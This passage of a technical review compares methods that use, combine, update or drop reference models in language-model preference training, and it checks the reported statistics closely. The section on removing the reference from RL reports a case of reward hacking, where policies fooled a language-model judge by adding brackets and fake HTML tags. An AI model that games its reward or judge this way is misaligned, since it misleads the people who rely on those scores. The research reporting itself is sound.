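The largest gain over DPO, 6.5 points on math, is uncertain. The test set has 242 pairs, so the gain amounts to about 16 pairs. The standard deviations across runs are 5.4 and 5.2. With five runs per method, the difference is about 1.9 standard errors if the runs are independent. Le and colleagues call a result statistically different when the gap exceeds half a standard deviation, but that threshold is only 0.8 standard errors here. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, nearly half the time.

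The consistency of the results is better evidence, since MRPO came out ahead of DPO in all 12 comparisons, including those on the small datasets. Le and colleagues also trained on three larger datasets, with three runs each. With Llama as the policy, accuracy rose from 68.9 to 73.6 on HelpSteer, from 69.8 to 72.9 on UltraFeedback and from 75.6 to 79.2 on Nectar. With Mistral as the policy, the gains were between 0.2 and 1.2 points.

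But Le and colleagues score MRPO by the policy's log-ratio to the combined reference and the other methods by its log-ratio to a single reference, so the results aren't directly comparable. In the worked example above, MRPO ranks the pair correctly before any training, and it would rank the pair incorrectly if the shorter response were preferred. When the second reference gives both responses much lower probabilities than the first does, the clipping bands produce an initial preference for the less probable response, which is usually the longer one. It is unknown how much of MRPO's lead comes from this initial preference. The same problem affects the reward margin (the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses), which was about 10–20% larger for MRPO.

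The scoring may also be unfair to the other multi-reference methods, which were trained with several references but are scored with only one. This could explain Multi-DPO's 41.1%, which is clearly below the 50% expected from chance. The baselines also changed between versions of the paper. The preprint gave Multi-DPO 45.6 and 51.3 on math. The published version gives the same scores to "Mean Ref", which its main text doesn't describe, and lower ones to Multi-DPO.

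The best evidence for MRPO comes from judging generated text, which avoids these problems. In the published paper, GPT-4o compared answers from the MRPO and DPO models trained on Nectar, using 300 prompts from each of two sets. On prompts from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, MRPO won 45.0% of the comparisons and lost 31.3%. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it won 24.0% and lost 15.3%. Both differences are larger than the random choice of prompts would easily produce, but another training run might give different figures.

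Le and colleagues also trained with three references on UltraFeedback, this time updating all the parameters, and tested the results on six standard benchmarks. The average scores were:

| Policy | Before training | DPO | MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 62.6 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama | 51.0 | 51.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 54.5 | 54.0 | 55.3 |

The gains of about one point come mostly from one or two benchmarks per model. Mistral scored 6.8 points higher than with DPO on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but its average on the other five benchmarks did not improve. For Llama, most of the gain came from 5.8 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. All three models scored slightly lower than with DPO on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. With two references instead of three, the average gains were 0.4 points for Mistral and 0.8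 for Llama. The paper does not report how much any of these scores vary across repeated runs.

Clipping turned out to be essential. Le and colleagues varied $\epsilon_{\max}$ on the math dataset with Llama as the policy, once with a second reference from the same family (a Llama fine-tuned on other data) and once with Mistral:

| $\epsilon_{\max}$ | Accuracy, same family | Accuracy, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
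| 0 (equals DPO) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| No clipping | 0.51 | 0.45 |

With Mistral as the reference and little or no clipping, the loss sometimes rose to 10 or to infinity. With the related Llama, training was stable at every setting, but the best gain was only 2 points. So Mistral could help more than Llama, but it also made training unstable. The large gain appeared at only one of the four nonzero settings, and the 0.61 accuracy may be slightly inflated if Le and colleagues chose that setting using the same test-set results.

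### A small policy with seven references

Wu and Echarghaoui used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the policy. Their references were this model and six larger ones from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Yi and Phi families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They trained for one pass on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe responses, and used 1,000 pairs for validation and 1,000 for testing.

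They considered MRPO's per-pair weights statistically unsound and proposed four other rules:

- **Validation confidence.** Before training, measure how sharply each reference separates the two responses in validation pairs, and set the weights in proportion to the average.
- **Validation accuracy.** Before training, count how often each reference gives the preferred response the higher probability per token, and set the weights in proportion to that.
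- **Sliding window.** During training, weight each reference by its confidence on the previous batch. A variant puts all the weight on the most confident reference.
- **Thompson sampling.** Before each batch, choose one reference by a method for repeated choice among options with unknown success rates. The method keeps a probability distribution for each reference's success rate, draws a value from each, and trains with the reference that has the highest draw. The choice counts as a success if accuracy on a random part of the validation set then rises.

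Wu and Echarghaoui tried the first three rules with both the MRPO and Multi-DPO losses. On SafeRLHF, all the new rules had a higher average accuracy than MRPO's own weights. But DPO with any single reference except Phi-3, the 14-billion-parameter model, beat every multi-reference run. The results on UltraFeedback were similar, except that validation-accuracy weights with the Multi-DPO loss had a higher average than the single references, by a margin that was small compared with the error bars. Multi-DPO matched or beat MRPO in almost every comparison, the reverse of what Le and colleagues found.

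Phi-3 accounts for some of the failures. It was the most confident reference and often wrong, so the rules based on confidence gave it most of the weight, and their accuracy was close to that of DPO with Phi-3 alone. Validation-accuracy weights were much closer to uniform. Their rank correlation with the results of single-reference DPO was only 0.02 on SafeRLHF and 0.17 on UltraFeedback, so their success doesn't show that the rule found the most useful references.

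Thompson sampling had too little information to learn from. The runs lasted 100 batches on SafeRLHF and 200 on UltraFeedback, so each reference got an average of about 14 and 29 trials, respectively. If a third of the trials succeeded, the standard error of a reference's estimated success rate would be 13 percentage points on SafeRLHF and 9 on UltraFeedback. Validation accuracy didn't change in roughly 30–40% of batches, and these counted as failures.

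Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference mainly keeps the policy's language coherent, while the preference pairs supply almost all of the training signal. They compare the reference's role to that of zero in ridge regression, a statistical method that keeps estimates stable by pulling them towards zero, even though zero isn't believed to be the right answer. On this view, choosing references carefully or combining them would help little.

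Their evidence has limits, most of which they acknowledge. They used five random seeds for SafeRLHF and three for UltraFeedback, ran only small trials of other learning rates, and did not tune β. Some of their statements also conflict. One passage says that MRPO's original weights and the sliding-window rule failed on UltraFeedback, while another says that the original weights and the validation-accuracy rule failed. The second is probably a slip, since validation accuracy produced their best UltraFeedback result. The abstract's claim that six of the seven single references beat all the multi-reference methods does not account for that result. The abstract also claims that all four rules beat MRPO's weights on both datasets, but the original weights produced no score on UltraFeedback to compare with.

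### Whether MRPO's weights leak labels

The main theoretical objection to MRPO's weights is that they depend on the labels. Wu and Echarghaoui argue that computing each weight from the same labeled pair used in the loss makes the training loss too low and leads to overfitting.

The formula doesn't support this. It uses only the absolute difference between two log-probabilities, so swapping the preferred and rejected responses leaves every weight unchanged. In the earlier example, the gaps are 100 and 170 whichever response people chose. The swap doesn't change the adaptive band either, so a method can compute both the weights and the band for a pair that nobody has labeled.

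The weights don't consistently lower the loss either. Suppose one reference assigns the preferred response a log-probability 3 higher than the rejected one, and another assigns it a log-probability 1 lower. MRPO's rule gives these references weights of 0.75 and 0.25. With β = 1 and a policy that finds both responses equally likely, the Multi-DPO loss is 2.36, compared with 1.68 for equal weights. If we swap the labels, the loss is 0.36, compared with 0.68 for equal weights. The rule raises the loss when the more confident reference agrees with the label, because the policy then has a larger gap to exceed, and lowers it when that reference disagrees.

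The better objections to weights that vary by pair don't involve the labels. The same response gets a different combined-reference probability depending on which response it is paired with, so the loss no longer corresponds to a single penalized objective with a single optimal policy. Weights based on confidence also favor references that are confidently wrong, as Phi-3 was.

### Why some runs diverged

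In Wu and Echarghaoui's UltraFeedback experiments with MRPO's original weights, gradients became undefined by the fifth batch under both losses. Lowering the learning rate and clipping gradients did not help.

Very large numbers plausibly caused the failures that Le and colleagues saw without clipping. A mismatch of hundreds in log-probability produces a huge loss. The harmonic mean also contains the reciprocal of each probability, which overflows in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic once the log-probability falls below about −89. A response of a few hundred tokens can easily reach that value. The usual remedy is to work with logarithms throughout.

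Wu and Echarghaoui already did that. They also divided each log-probability by the length of the response, so their numbers were small. They suggest that the remaining problem is the combined reference itself, which they describe as highly sensitive to tiny changes in the individual references. For each response it is

$$L = -\log\sum_k\alpha_k e^{-\ell_k}$$

where $\ell_k$ is reference $k$'s average log-probability per token. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\ell_k$ is $\alpha_k e^{-\ell_k}$ divided by the sum. These derivatives lie between zero and one and add up to one. If every reference's value changes by 0.01, $L$ changes by at most 0.01, and β = 0.1 then reduces the effect to 0.001. Fixed weights therefore can't make the expression unstable in the way they describe.

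They also suggest that UltraFeedback's longer responses amplify instability. Averaging per token should largely prevent that in the loss, and DPO with each single reference ran on the same data without failing. The cause remains unidentified, and a fault in the multi-reference code is a real possibility. Wu and Echarghaoui have published their code, so others could check.

### Why the two studies disagree

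The most visible difference is policy size, and it probably matters. In their preprint, Le and colleagues tested TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, as the policy, with Mistral as the second reference. The average benchmark score was 38.9 before training, 39.2 with DPO and 39.4 with MRPO. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy might therefore gain almost nothing from MRPO even under their settings. But a small policy wouldn't explain why seven references did worse than one.

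The treatment of outlying references could partly explain Multi-DPO's advantage in Wu and Echarghaoui's runs. Their own loss, as written, does not clip around the first reference, so one badly calibrated model can dominate the harmonic mean. Averaging separate losses, as Multi-DPO does, limits that model's influence more. A run without Phi-3 would test this explanation, but they used all seven references in every multi-reference experiment.

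The two studies also apply β = 0.1 to different quantities. Le and colleagues apply it to the total log-probability of a response, and Wu and Echarghaoui to the average per token. For 200-token responses, this gives the reference about 200 times less influence in Wu and Echarghaoui's study. If two references there differ by 0.5 per token in the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses, the argument of the sigmoid in the loss changes by 0.05, and the size of the training step by only about 2.5%. It is therefore unsurprising that six references gave similar results when used alone, and the finding that the choice of reference hardly matters may largely reflect this setting.

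By the same reasoning, the multi-reference runs should also have been close to the single-reference ones. They were not, which again suggests that a reference such as Phi-3 was extreme or that the implementation was faulty. In either case, the study would be weak evidence against multi-reference training in general.

The studies also measure accuracy differently. Wu and Echarghaoui check whether the trained policy gives the preferred response a higher probability per token than the rejected one, without using the references. This can disagree with a measure based on implicit reward. Suppose training raises the preferred response's log-probability per token from −1.4 to −1.2 and lowers the rejected one's from −1.0 to −1.1. An implicit reward measured against the starting model ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still finds the rejected response more likely. Wu and Echarghaoui's measure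 has the advantage of treating every method alike, though neither measure captures the quality of the text that the policy writes.

Le and colleagues also did not test DPO with the other model as the only reference. MRPO helped Llama more than it helped Mistral, which they attribute to Mistral being the stronger model on these tasks. A single better reference might therefore have produced much of the gain. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that a stronger reference improved DPO when it suited the policy, but training Tulu-2-7B with a Mistral model as the reference brought no improvement over the original Tulu. The best β was 1.0 with a suitable stronger reference, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the reference was the policy's own starting point. Both multi-reference studies fixed β at 0.1 for every method, which could therefore have favored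 either one reference or several.

### Choosing one source for each response

*InfiFPO* (2025) reports gains with a larger policy and more references than Le and colleagues used, but it mostly selects among the references instead of averaging them. The policy is Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. The references are the starting version of Phi-4 and five other models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, including some specialized in code and math.

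The derivation starts with the geometric mean from the exact reverse-KL solution. The training method makes three changes to it. It divides each model's log-probability for a response by that model's own token count, because models that split text into more tokens tend to give it a lower total log-probability. It clips each source against the starting policy. Finally, for each response, it gives all the weight to the source whose probability differs most from the current policy's, on the grounds that this source probably has the most to add.

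Unlike MRPO's weights, this clipping depends on the labels. It keeps a source's probability for the preferred response from falling below the starting policy's, and its probability for the rejected response from rising above the starting policy's. The reference therefore favors the preferred response at least as strongly as the starting policy does. When training begins, the implicit reward gap is zero or negative on every pair, and each step is at least as large as DPO's would be with the same β and length normalization. Because the policy is trained to exceed the reference's preference, a source that ranks a pair badly can't set a target below the policy's starting point. A single bad source thus can't cause the kind of damage that Phi-3 may have caused in Wu and Echarghaoui's runs.

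*InfiFPO* reports that Phi-4's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 79.95 before training to 83.33 after, though some of that gain presumably comes from the preference data alone. It also reports better results than existing preference-optimization and model-fusion methods. These results don't establish that averaging references helps, because only one source supplies the reference probability for each response.

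Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between MRPO and single-reference DPO since Wu and Echarghaoui's paper. A decisive experiment would train a policy of at least 7 billion parameters, tune β separately for each method, test each outside model as the only reference, and judge the text the trained policies produce.

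## Building one better reference by averaging or updating it

Each extra reference is another model to run. In reinforcement learning, it has to process every sampled response in full, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes as compute-intensive at scale. Some methods therefore keep a single reference and try to improve it by averaging the parameters of several models or by replacing the reference during training. Others drop the reference altogether.

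### Averaging the parameters of two models

*SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a pretrained model twice on the same instructions, changing only the random seed, and averages the two models' parameters with equal weight. The resulting "model soup" is the same size as one model. PPO then starts from one of the two fine-tuned models and uses the soup as the reference for its KL penalty.

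They chose the soup because it already scored better before any reinforcement learning. Average reward rose towards the midpoint of the line between the two fine-tuned models, then fell.

GPT-4 Turbo compared SALSA's answers with those of ordinary PPO. In the table, a tie counts as half a win, and the number in brackets is the distance from 50% in standard errors, calculated from the paper's counts:

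| Model | MT-Bench (80 two-turn questions) | Arena-Hard (500 questions) | UltraFeedback (about 2,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% (1.1) | 54.0% (3.1) | 50.8% (1.0) |
| Mistral-7B | 51.9% (0.8) | 54.4% (3.3) | 52.4% (3.2) |
| Gemma-2B | 57.2% (3.2) | 53.7% (2.2) | 50.7% (1.5) |

On Arena-Hard with Llama, for example, SALSA won 102 comparisons, lost 62 and tied 335. If the methods were equally good, the gap between wins and losses would have a standard error of about √164 ≈ 12.8, so a gap of 40 is 3.1 standard errors. The Arena-Hard results are unlikely to be noise from the choice of questions. Two of the three MT-Bench results could easily be noise. The third is a gap of 3.2 standard errors, but that figure treats the two turns of each conversation as independent, which they aren't. If they were completely dependent, the gap would be 2.3 standard errors.

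This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which the paper doesn't report. On Arena-Hard, the PPO baseline that SALSA beat had also hardly improved on the supervised model it started from, scoring only 50.4–50.6% against it. PPO used β = 0.2 and SALSA used 0.01. Chegini and colleagues say that these were the best settings for each method, and that PPO at 0.01 produced gibberish. They report no win rates for the untrained soup or for PPO started from the soup, so some of the gain may simply come from the soup being a better model.

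SALSA has its own failure at high β, where responses shrank towards zero length. The policy doesn't start at the soup, so it incurs a penalty on every token from the first step, and an empty response avoids that penalty entirely.

Chegini and colleagues also tried averaging two KL penalties, the objective whose exact solution uses the geometric mean of the two reference models. With Mistral, this method won 69 comparisons against PPO and lost 85 on one benchmark, and won 20 and lost 29 on the other. Each gap is 1.3 standard errors, so the method showed no benefit over PPO but wasn't clearly worse. The paper doesn't report β for this run.

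### Why weight averaging needs a shared start

The geometric and arithmetic means in earlier sections use only the probabilities that models assign to responses, so the models can have different architectures. Averaging parameters, however, requires models of the same architecture and size whose corresponding parameters serve similar functions.

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that doesn't compute it. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by an outgoing weight. If both weights are 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second, the units' outputs add up to the network's input. Swapping the two units doesn't change this sum, but averaging the original network's weights with the swapped network's makes every weight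 zero, so the output is always zero.

Separately pretrained models can differ in this way throughout. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model usually keep their units aligned, and Chegini and colleagues cite earlier findings that such models often lie in a shared region of low error, where points between them also work well. (The same property allows averaging of models trained on different rewards.)

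If two models have moved only slightly from their shared start, their logits, the scores that a network converts into token probabilities, change almost linearly with their parameters. Averaging the parameters then roughly averages the logits, which gives the normalized geometric mean of the two next-token distributions. SALSA's soup may therefore be close to a token-by-token geometric mean. Unlike the soup, two separate KL penalties also penalize the policy at each token for the disagreement between the references, and the policy can lower this added penalty by writing shorter responses.

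### Updating the reference during training

A fixed reference can also slow training. In DPO, the step on a pair shrinks as the policy separates the two responses more than the reference does. With β = 0.05, an extra separation of 40 in log-probability gives an implicit reward gap of 2, and the step is proportional to $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$. Copying the policy into the reference resets the gap to zero and raises this factor to 0.5, so the next step is about four times as large.

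Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, built TR-DPO (trust-region DPO) on this idea. They suggest that the shrinking steps make it hard to reverse a known problem with DPO, in which both responses in a pair lose probability to text outside the dataset. TR-DPO updates the reference's parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ from the policy's parameters $\theta$ by one of two rules:

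$$\text{soft, at each step:}\quad \theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \mu\,\theta + (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} \qquad\qquad \text{hard, every } \tau \text{ steps:}\quad \theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \theta$$

The soft rule makes the reference a running weight average of past policies, all of which share a start by construction.

TR-DPO won more comparisons than it lost against DPO in 8 of 12 tests on dialogue and summarization, which used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. In one of the paper's headline results, wins exceeded losses by 8.4 points on summarization with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. That gap is about two standard errors, and it is puzzling because the listed settings allow only one late update to the reference. The run lasts about 573 steps and τ is 512, so the method replaces the reference about 60 steps before the end, when the learning rate has fallen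 to about an eighth of its peak.

The results with Llama-3-8B are more convincing because the score rises as the reference is updated more often. DPO scored 18.2% on AlpacaEval 2, measured as a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. TR-DPO scored 20.3%, 21.7%, 24.3% and 27.7% with τ at 256, 128, 64 and 32. But the DPO score comes from another paper, and Gorbatovski and colleagues appear to have chosen τ on the same benchmark.

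Updating the reference too often, with τ below 16 or μ = 0.9, made training unstable. That instability is hard to reconcile with the good results at μ = 0.6, because at that value the soft rule as written leaves an old reference with only 1% of its weight after five steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the soft update as happening once every fixed number of steps, which would resolve the conflict if the experiments worked that way.

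Even a stable schedule lets the policy drift. Suppose each stage of training reaches its exact optimum before the reference is replaced. Each stage then multiplies the reference's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, and after $i$ stages

$$\pi_i(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(i\,r(y)/\beta\big)$$

This is the optimum for a single run with penalty $\beta/i$. In the earlier example, the original reference gave response B 20%, and B's reward was one point higher than A's. With β = 1, B has 40% after one stage, 65% after two, 83% after three and 99.98% after ten. A single run with a fixed reference and β = 0.1 also gives 99.98%. A moving reference limits how far the policy goes in each stage but not how far it goes in total, so an error in B's reward compounds with every update.

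If this were the whole effect, a lower β would do just as well. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derived the same equivalence and tested it on summarization, with a large reward model as the judge. No fixed β that they tried with Pythia 1B matched the result of resetting the reference. These are the win rates against a reference summary:

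| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Reference resets helped GRPO greatly in three of four cases but hardly helped DPO. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward model. In their runs, continuing to train after the reward levelled off moved the policy to regions where small parameter changes barely affect the reward and where the reward model was more accurate, so each reset gave training a better starting point. DPO has no reward model, so it doesn't benefit in this way. They note that resets need many more gradient steps.

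Developers of reasoning models use resets mainly to keep long runs going. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes eight successive GRPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with β = 0.0001. The team copied the policy into the reference when validation scores fell or stalled, and scores recovered after one sharp drop in coding performance. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's stored state, and some coincided with other changes to the training setup, so it is unclear how much the new reference contributed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes its reference periodically. Its method rewards shorter reasoning and uses the penalty for diverging from the reference to keep the policy from abruptly learning to end its reasoning too early.

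### Removing the reference from DPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference and used the policy's average log-probability per token as the implicit reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens, and γ is the margin by which the preferred response should outscore the rejected one. They argue that a model generates text without using a reference, so training shouldn't use one either. After DPO training, the policy gave the preferred response the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

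SimPO can also be read as length-normalized DPO with a uniform reference, which gives every token the same probability. Every response then has the same average log-probability under the reference, so the reference terms cancel from the loss.

Several other losses don't use a reference model. RRHF and SLiC-HF penalize the policy when the rejected response scores too high relative to the preferred one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that CPO removes the reference by using an upper bound on the DPO loss. ORPO compares the odds of the two responses. Unlike SimPO, all four add a term that directly raises the preferred response's probability, which partly replaces the reference by keeping the policy near the data.

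With Llama-3-8B, the methods scored as follows. "Base" is a version that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, and "Instruct" is Meta's own.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Base | Arena-Hard, Base | AlpacaEval 2, Instruct | Arena-Hard, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 15.9% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| CPO | 10.8% | 5.8% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| ORPO | 12.2% | 10.8% | 28.5% | 25.8% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 23.4% | 44.7% | 33.8% |
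| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3% | 21.3% | 43.5% | 34.7% |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7% | 20.2% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

RRHF and SLiC-HF also scored below DPO in all four columns, so removing the reference doesn't by itself improve results. SimPO's advantage depends on its length normalization and margin. With a Mistral model, it scored 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2 against DPO's 15.1%, but only 11.9% without length normalization and 16.8% without the margin. Neither SimPO nor TR-DPO consistently outperforms the other.

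Policies trained with SimPO stayed fairly close to their starting point even without a penalty for moving away from it. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate, varied preference data and the models' resistance to forgetting. They saw no collapse with proper tuning, but warn that a SimPO policy could in principle reach a low loss while producing degenerate text.

### Removing the reference from reinforcement learning

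In reinforcement learning, the case for a reference depends heavily on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues compared training with no penalty, a fixed reference, resets, and gradient regularization, which uses no reference and instead penalizes the size of the reward's gradient. The first three rows give win rates on general instructions, and the rest give accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems, where they didn't report resets:

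| Reward | Qwen2.5 size | Before | No penalty | Fixed reference | Resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Check of the answer | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
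| Check of the answer | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the fixed reference lowered the small model's score by 8 points and made no real difference to the larger model's. When a language model judged the answers, the larger model trained without a penalty ended far below its starting score, even though the judge had the correct answers. In such runs, the policy learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags.

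This fits developers' differing practices. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the projects that dropped the penalty for checkable tasks, and Kimi among those that kept it for stability. *Scaling Up RL* argues that dropping it suits models that haven't yet had supervised fine-tuning, while models that already reason coherently benefit from a small penalty. In its tests, even β = 0.0001 slowed the narrowing of the policy's outputs.

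A reference can still be useful when the reward is correct. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with β = 0 the objective ignores the base model, which can lead to forgetting. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0, a policy that repeats one correct solution then scores as well as one that produces many. With a positive β, the optimal policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which preserves their relative probabilities under the base model.

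## Merging specialist models by distilling from several teachers

Some developers drop the reward and keep only the part of the objective that pulls the model towards fixed models. They train a separate specialist for each domain, such as math, coding or conversation, and then train a student model to match all of these specialists, which serve as its teachers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teachers only score it.

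Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) for a 309-billion-parameter model. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) then compared the method with other ways of merging specialists. DeepSeek (2026) merged more than ten teachers into DeepSeek-V4, and KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that learned from five. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the case closest to the usual multi-objective problem. The company merged an "agentic" expert in coding, reasoning and tool use with an "alignment" expert in helpfulness, safety and conversation.

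### One training step

The developer first fine-tunes a base model on examples from every domain. Copies of this model then go through reinforcement learning, one copy per domain, each with its own reward and settings. These are the teachers, and they no longer change. The student starts as another copy of the fine-tuned model and repeats four steps:

1. The student takes a prompt from a mixture of all the domains and writes an answer.
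2. The training system sends the answer to the teacher for that prompt's domain.
3. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token at that point in the text.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is the reverse KL divergence at each token position, averaged over the answer. With $d$ for the prompt's domain and $y_{<t}$ for the text before token $t$, it is

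$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_d(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Each KL term sums over the whole vocabulary, but we can estimate its gradient from the one token that the student actually wrote. The signal for that token is the gap between the two models' log-probabilities:

$$A_t = \log\pi_d(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

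This gap replaces the advantage in GRPO, so the method fits into existing reinforcement learning code. Each token gets its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same one.

Suppose the student gives tokens A and B probabilities of 50% each at some position, and the teacher gives them 80% and 20%. The signal is +0.47 if the student writes A, which makes A more likely, and −0.92 if it writes B, which makes B less likely. The average over the student's choices is −0.22, the negative of the KL divergence.

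Ma and colleagues clip the signal to between −5 and +5 and minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{clip}(A_t,-5,5)\,\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

treating the clipped signal as a constant. A gap of 5 means that one model finds the token 148 times as likely as the other does. Tokens that the teacher prefers by that much can make up at most 0.7% of what the student writes, because the student gives them so little probability. No such limit applies to tokens that the teacher dislikes. The clip therefore mostly softens the penalty for writing something the teacher almost never would.

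The formula leaves out part of the full gradient. An early token affects everything after it, so the full gradient would also count later gaps against that token. The method counts only each token's own gap, which amounts to treating the sampled text as fixed. If the student can match the teacher in every context, both gradients lead to the same optimum. Otherwise, the student gets no direct signal to avoid openings that lead to text where it matches the teacher badly.

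### Where the reward went

Distilling from a specialist still optimizes a reward, because any such specialist $\pi_d$ is the optimal policy for its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_d/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the shared starting model. Moving the student towards the teacher is therefore the same as maximizing that reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the teacher is exactly optimal for the reward it was trained on, the student faces the same problem that the teacher solved, but with feedback on every token instead of one score per answer. By the same reasoning, a teacher that learned to exploit its reward will pass the exploit on to the student.

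Xiaomi's default objective still includes an explicit reward, added as α times an advantage computed from a check of the final answer. This objective resembles the KL-penalized one with the teacher as the reference and β = 1/α, so the student can improve on the teacher. Reflection AI uses no outside reward at this stage.

If each prompt is sent to only one teacher, the student doesn't get conflicting signals from different teachers on the same answer. If every teacher scored every answer with equal weight, the student would move toward the teachers' geometric mean, in which each of three specialists contributes only a third of its reward. DeepSeek's objective is a weighted sum of divergences from all the experts. The weights are probably each expert's share of the training mixture, because DeepSeek says that the student learns from the expert relevant to the task, and it sorts training samples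 by teacher. If the weights instead applied to every answer, as the formula literally states, the student would learn an average of the experts.

### One token or the whole vocabulary

DeepSeek found the one-token estimate too noisy and often unstable, so it computes the KL divergence over the full vocabulary. Reflection AI does the same and reports that this takes about as long as the one-token version. Its student samples only from the most likely tokens that together cover 99% of the probability. The full KL divergence still compares student and teacher on the excluded tokens, which a one-token estimate would miss because the student never samples them.

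Ma and colleagues tried a compromise that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. Restricting the KL sum to these tokens would give the student the wrong target. For a token to which the teacher gives probability $q$ and the student $p$, the term $p\log(p/q)$ is smallest at $p = q/e$, so the student would minimize the loss by giving each of the 64 tokens about 37% of the teacher's probability and moving the rest to tokens that the loss ignores. Adding $q - p$ to each term moves the minimum back to $p = q$. With this correction, the method did slightly worse overall than the one-token version, and training was no more stable.

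The size of the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities for a token may matter little. In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) replaced it with +1 when the teacher's probability was higher and −1 when it was lower. Across seven student-teacher pairs, average scores stayed within one point of the KL version. In one math test, they rewarded only the tokens to which the teacher gave at least 2.2 times the student's probability. These were fewer than 1.5% of all tokens, yet the student scored 64.5, compared with 64.1 for full KL. When every token got +1, including the few to which the teacher gave a much lower probability than the student did, the score was 40.3, below the student's starting score of 42.0.

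Most of the learning thus seems to come from a few strong disagreements. These tests used one teacher and students of up to 30 billion parameters, so they don't refute DeepSeek's experience with more than ten teachers and a far larger model.

### What the student keeps

Ma and colleagues' comparison started every method from the same fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B and used three domains. The table gives the share of each specialist's improvement that the merged model recovered, calculated from their benchmark scores:

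| Method | Math | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Mixed reinforcement learning on all domains | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes ("task arithmetic") | 72% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
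| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

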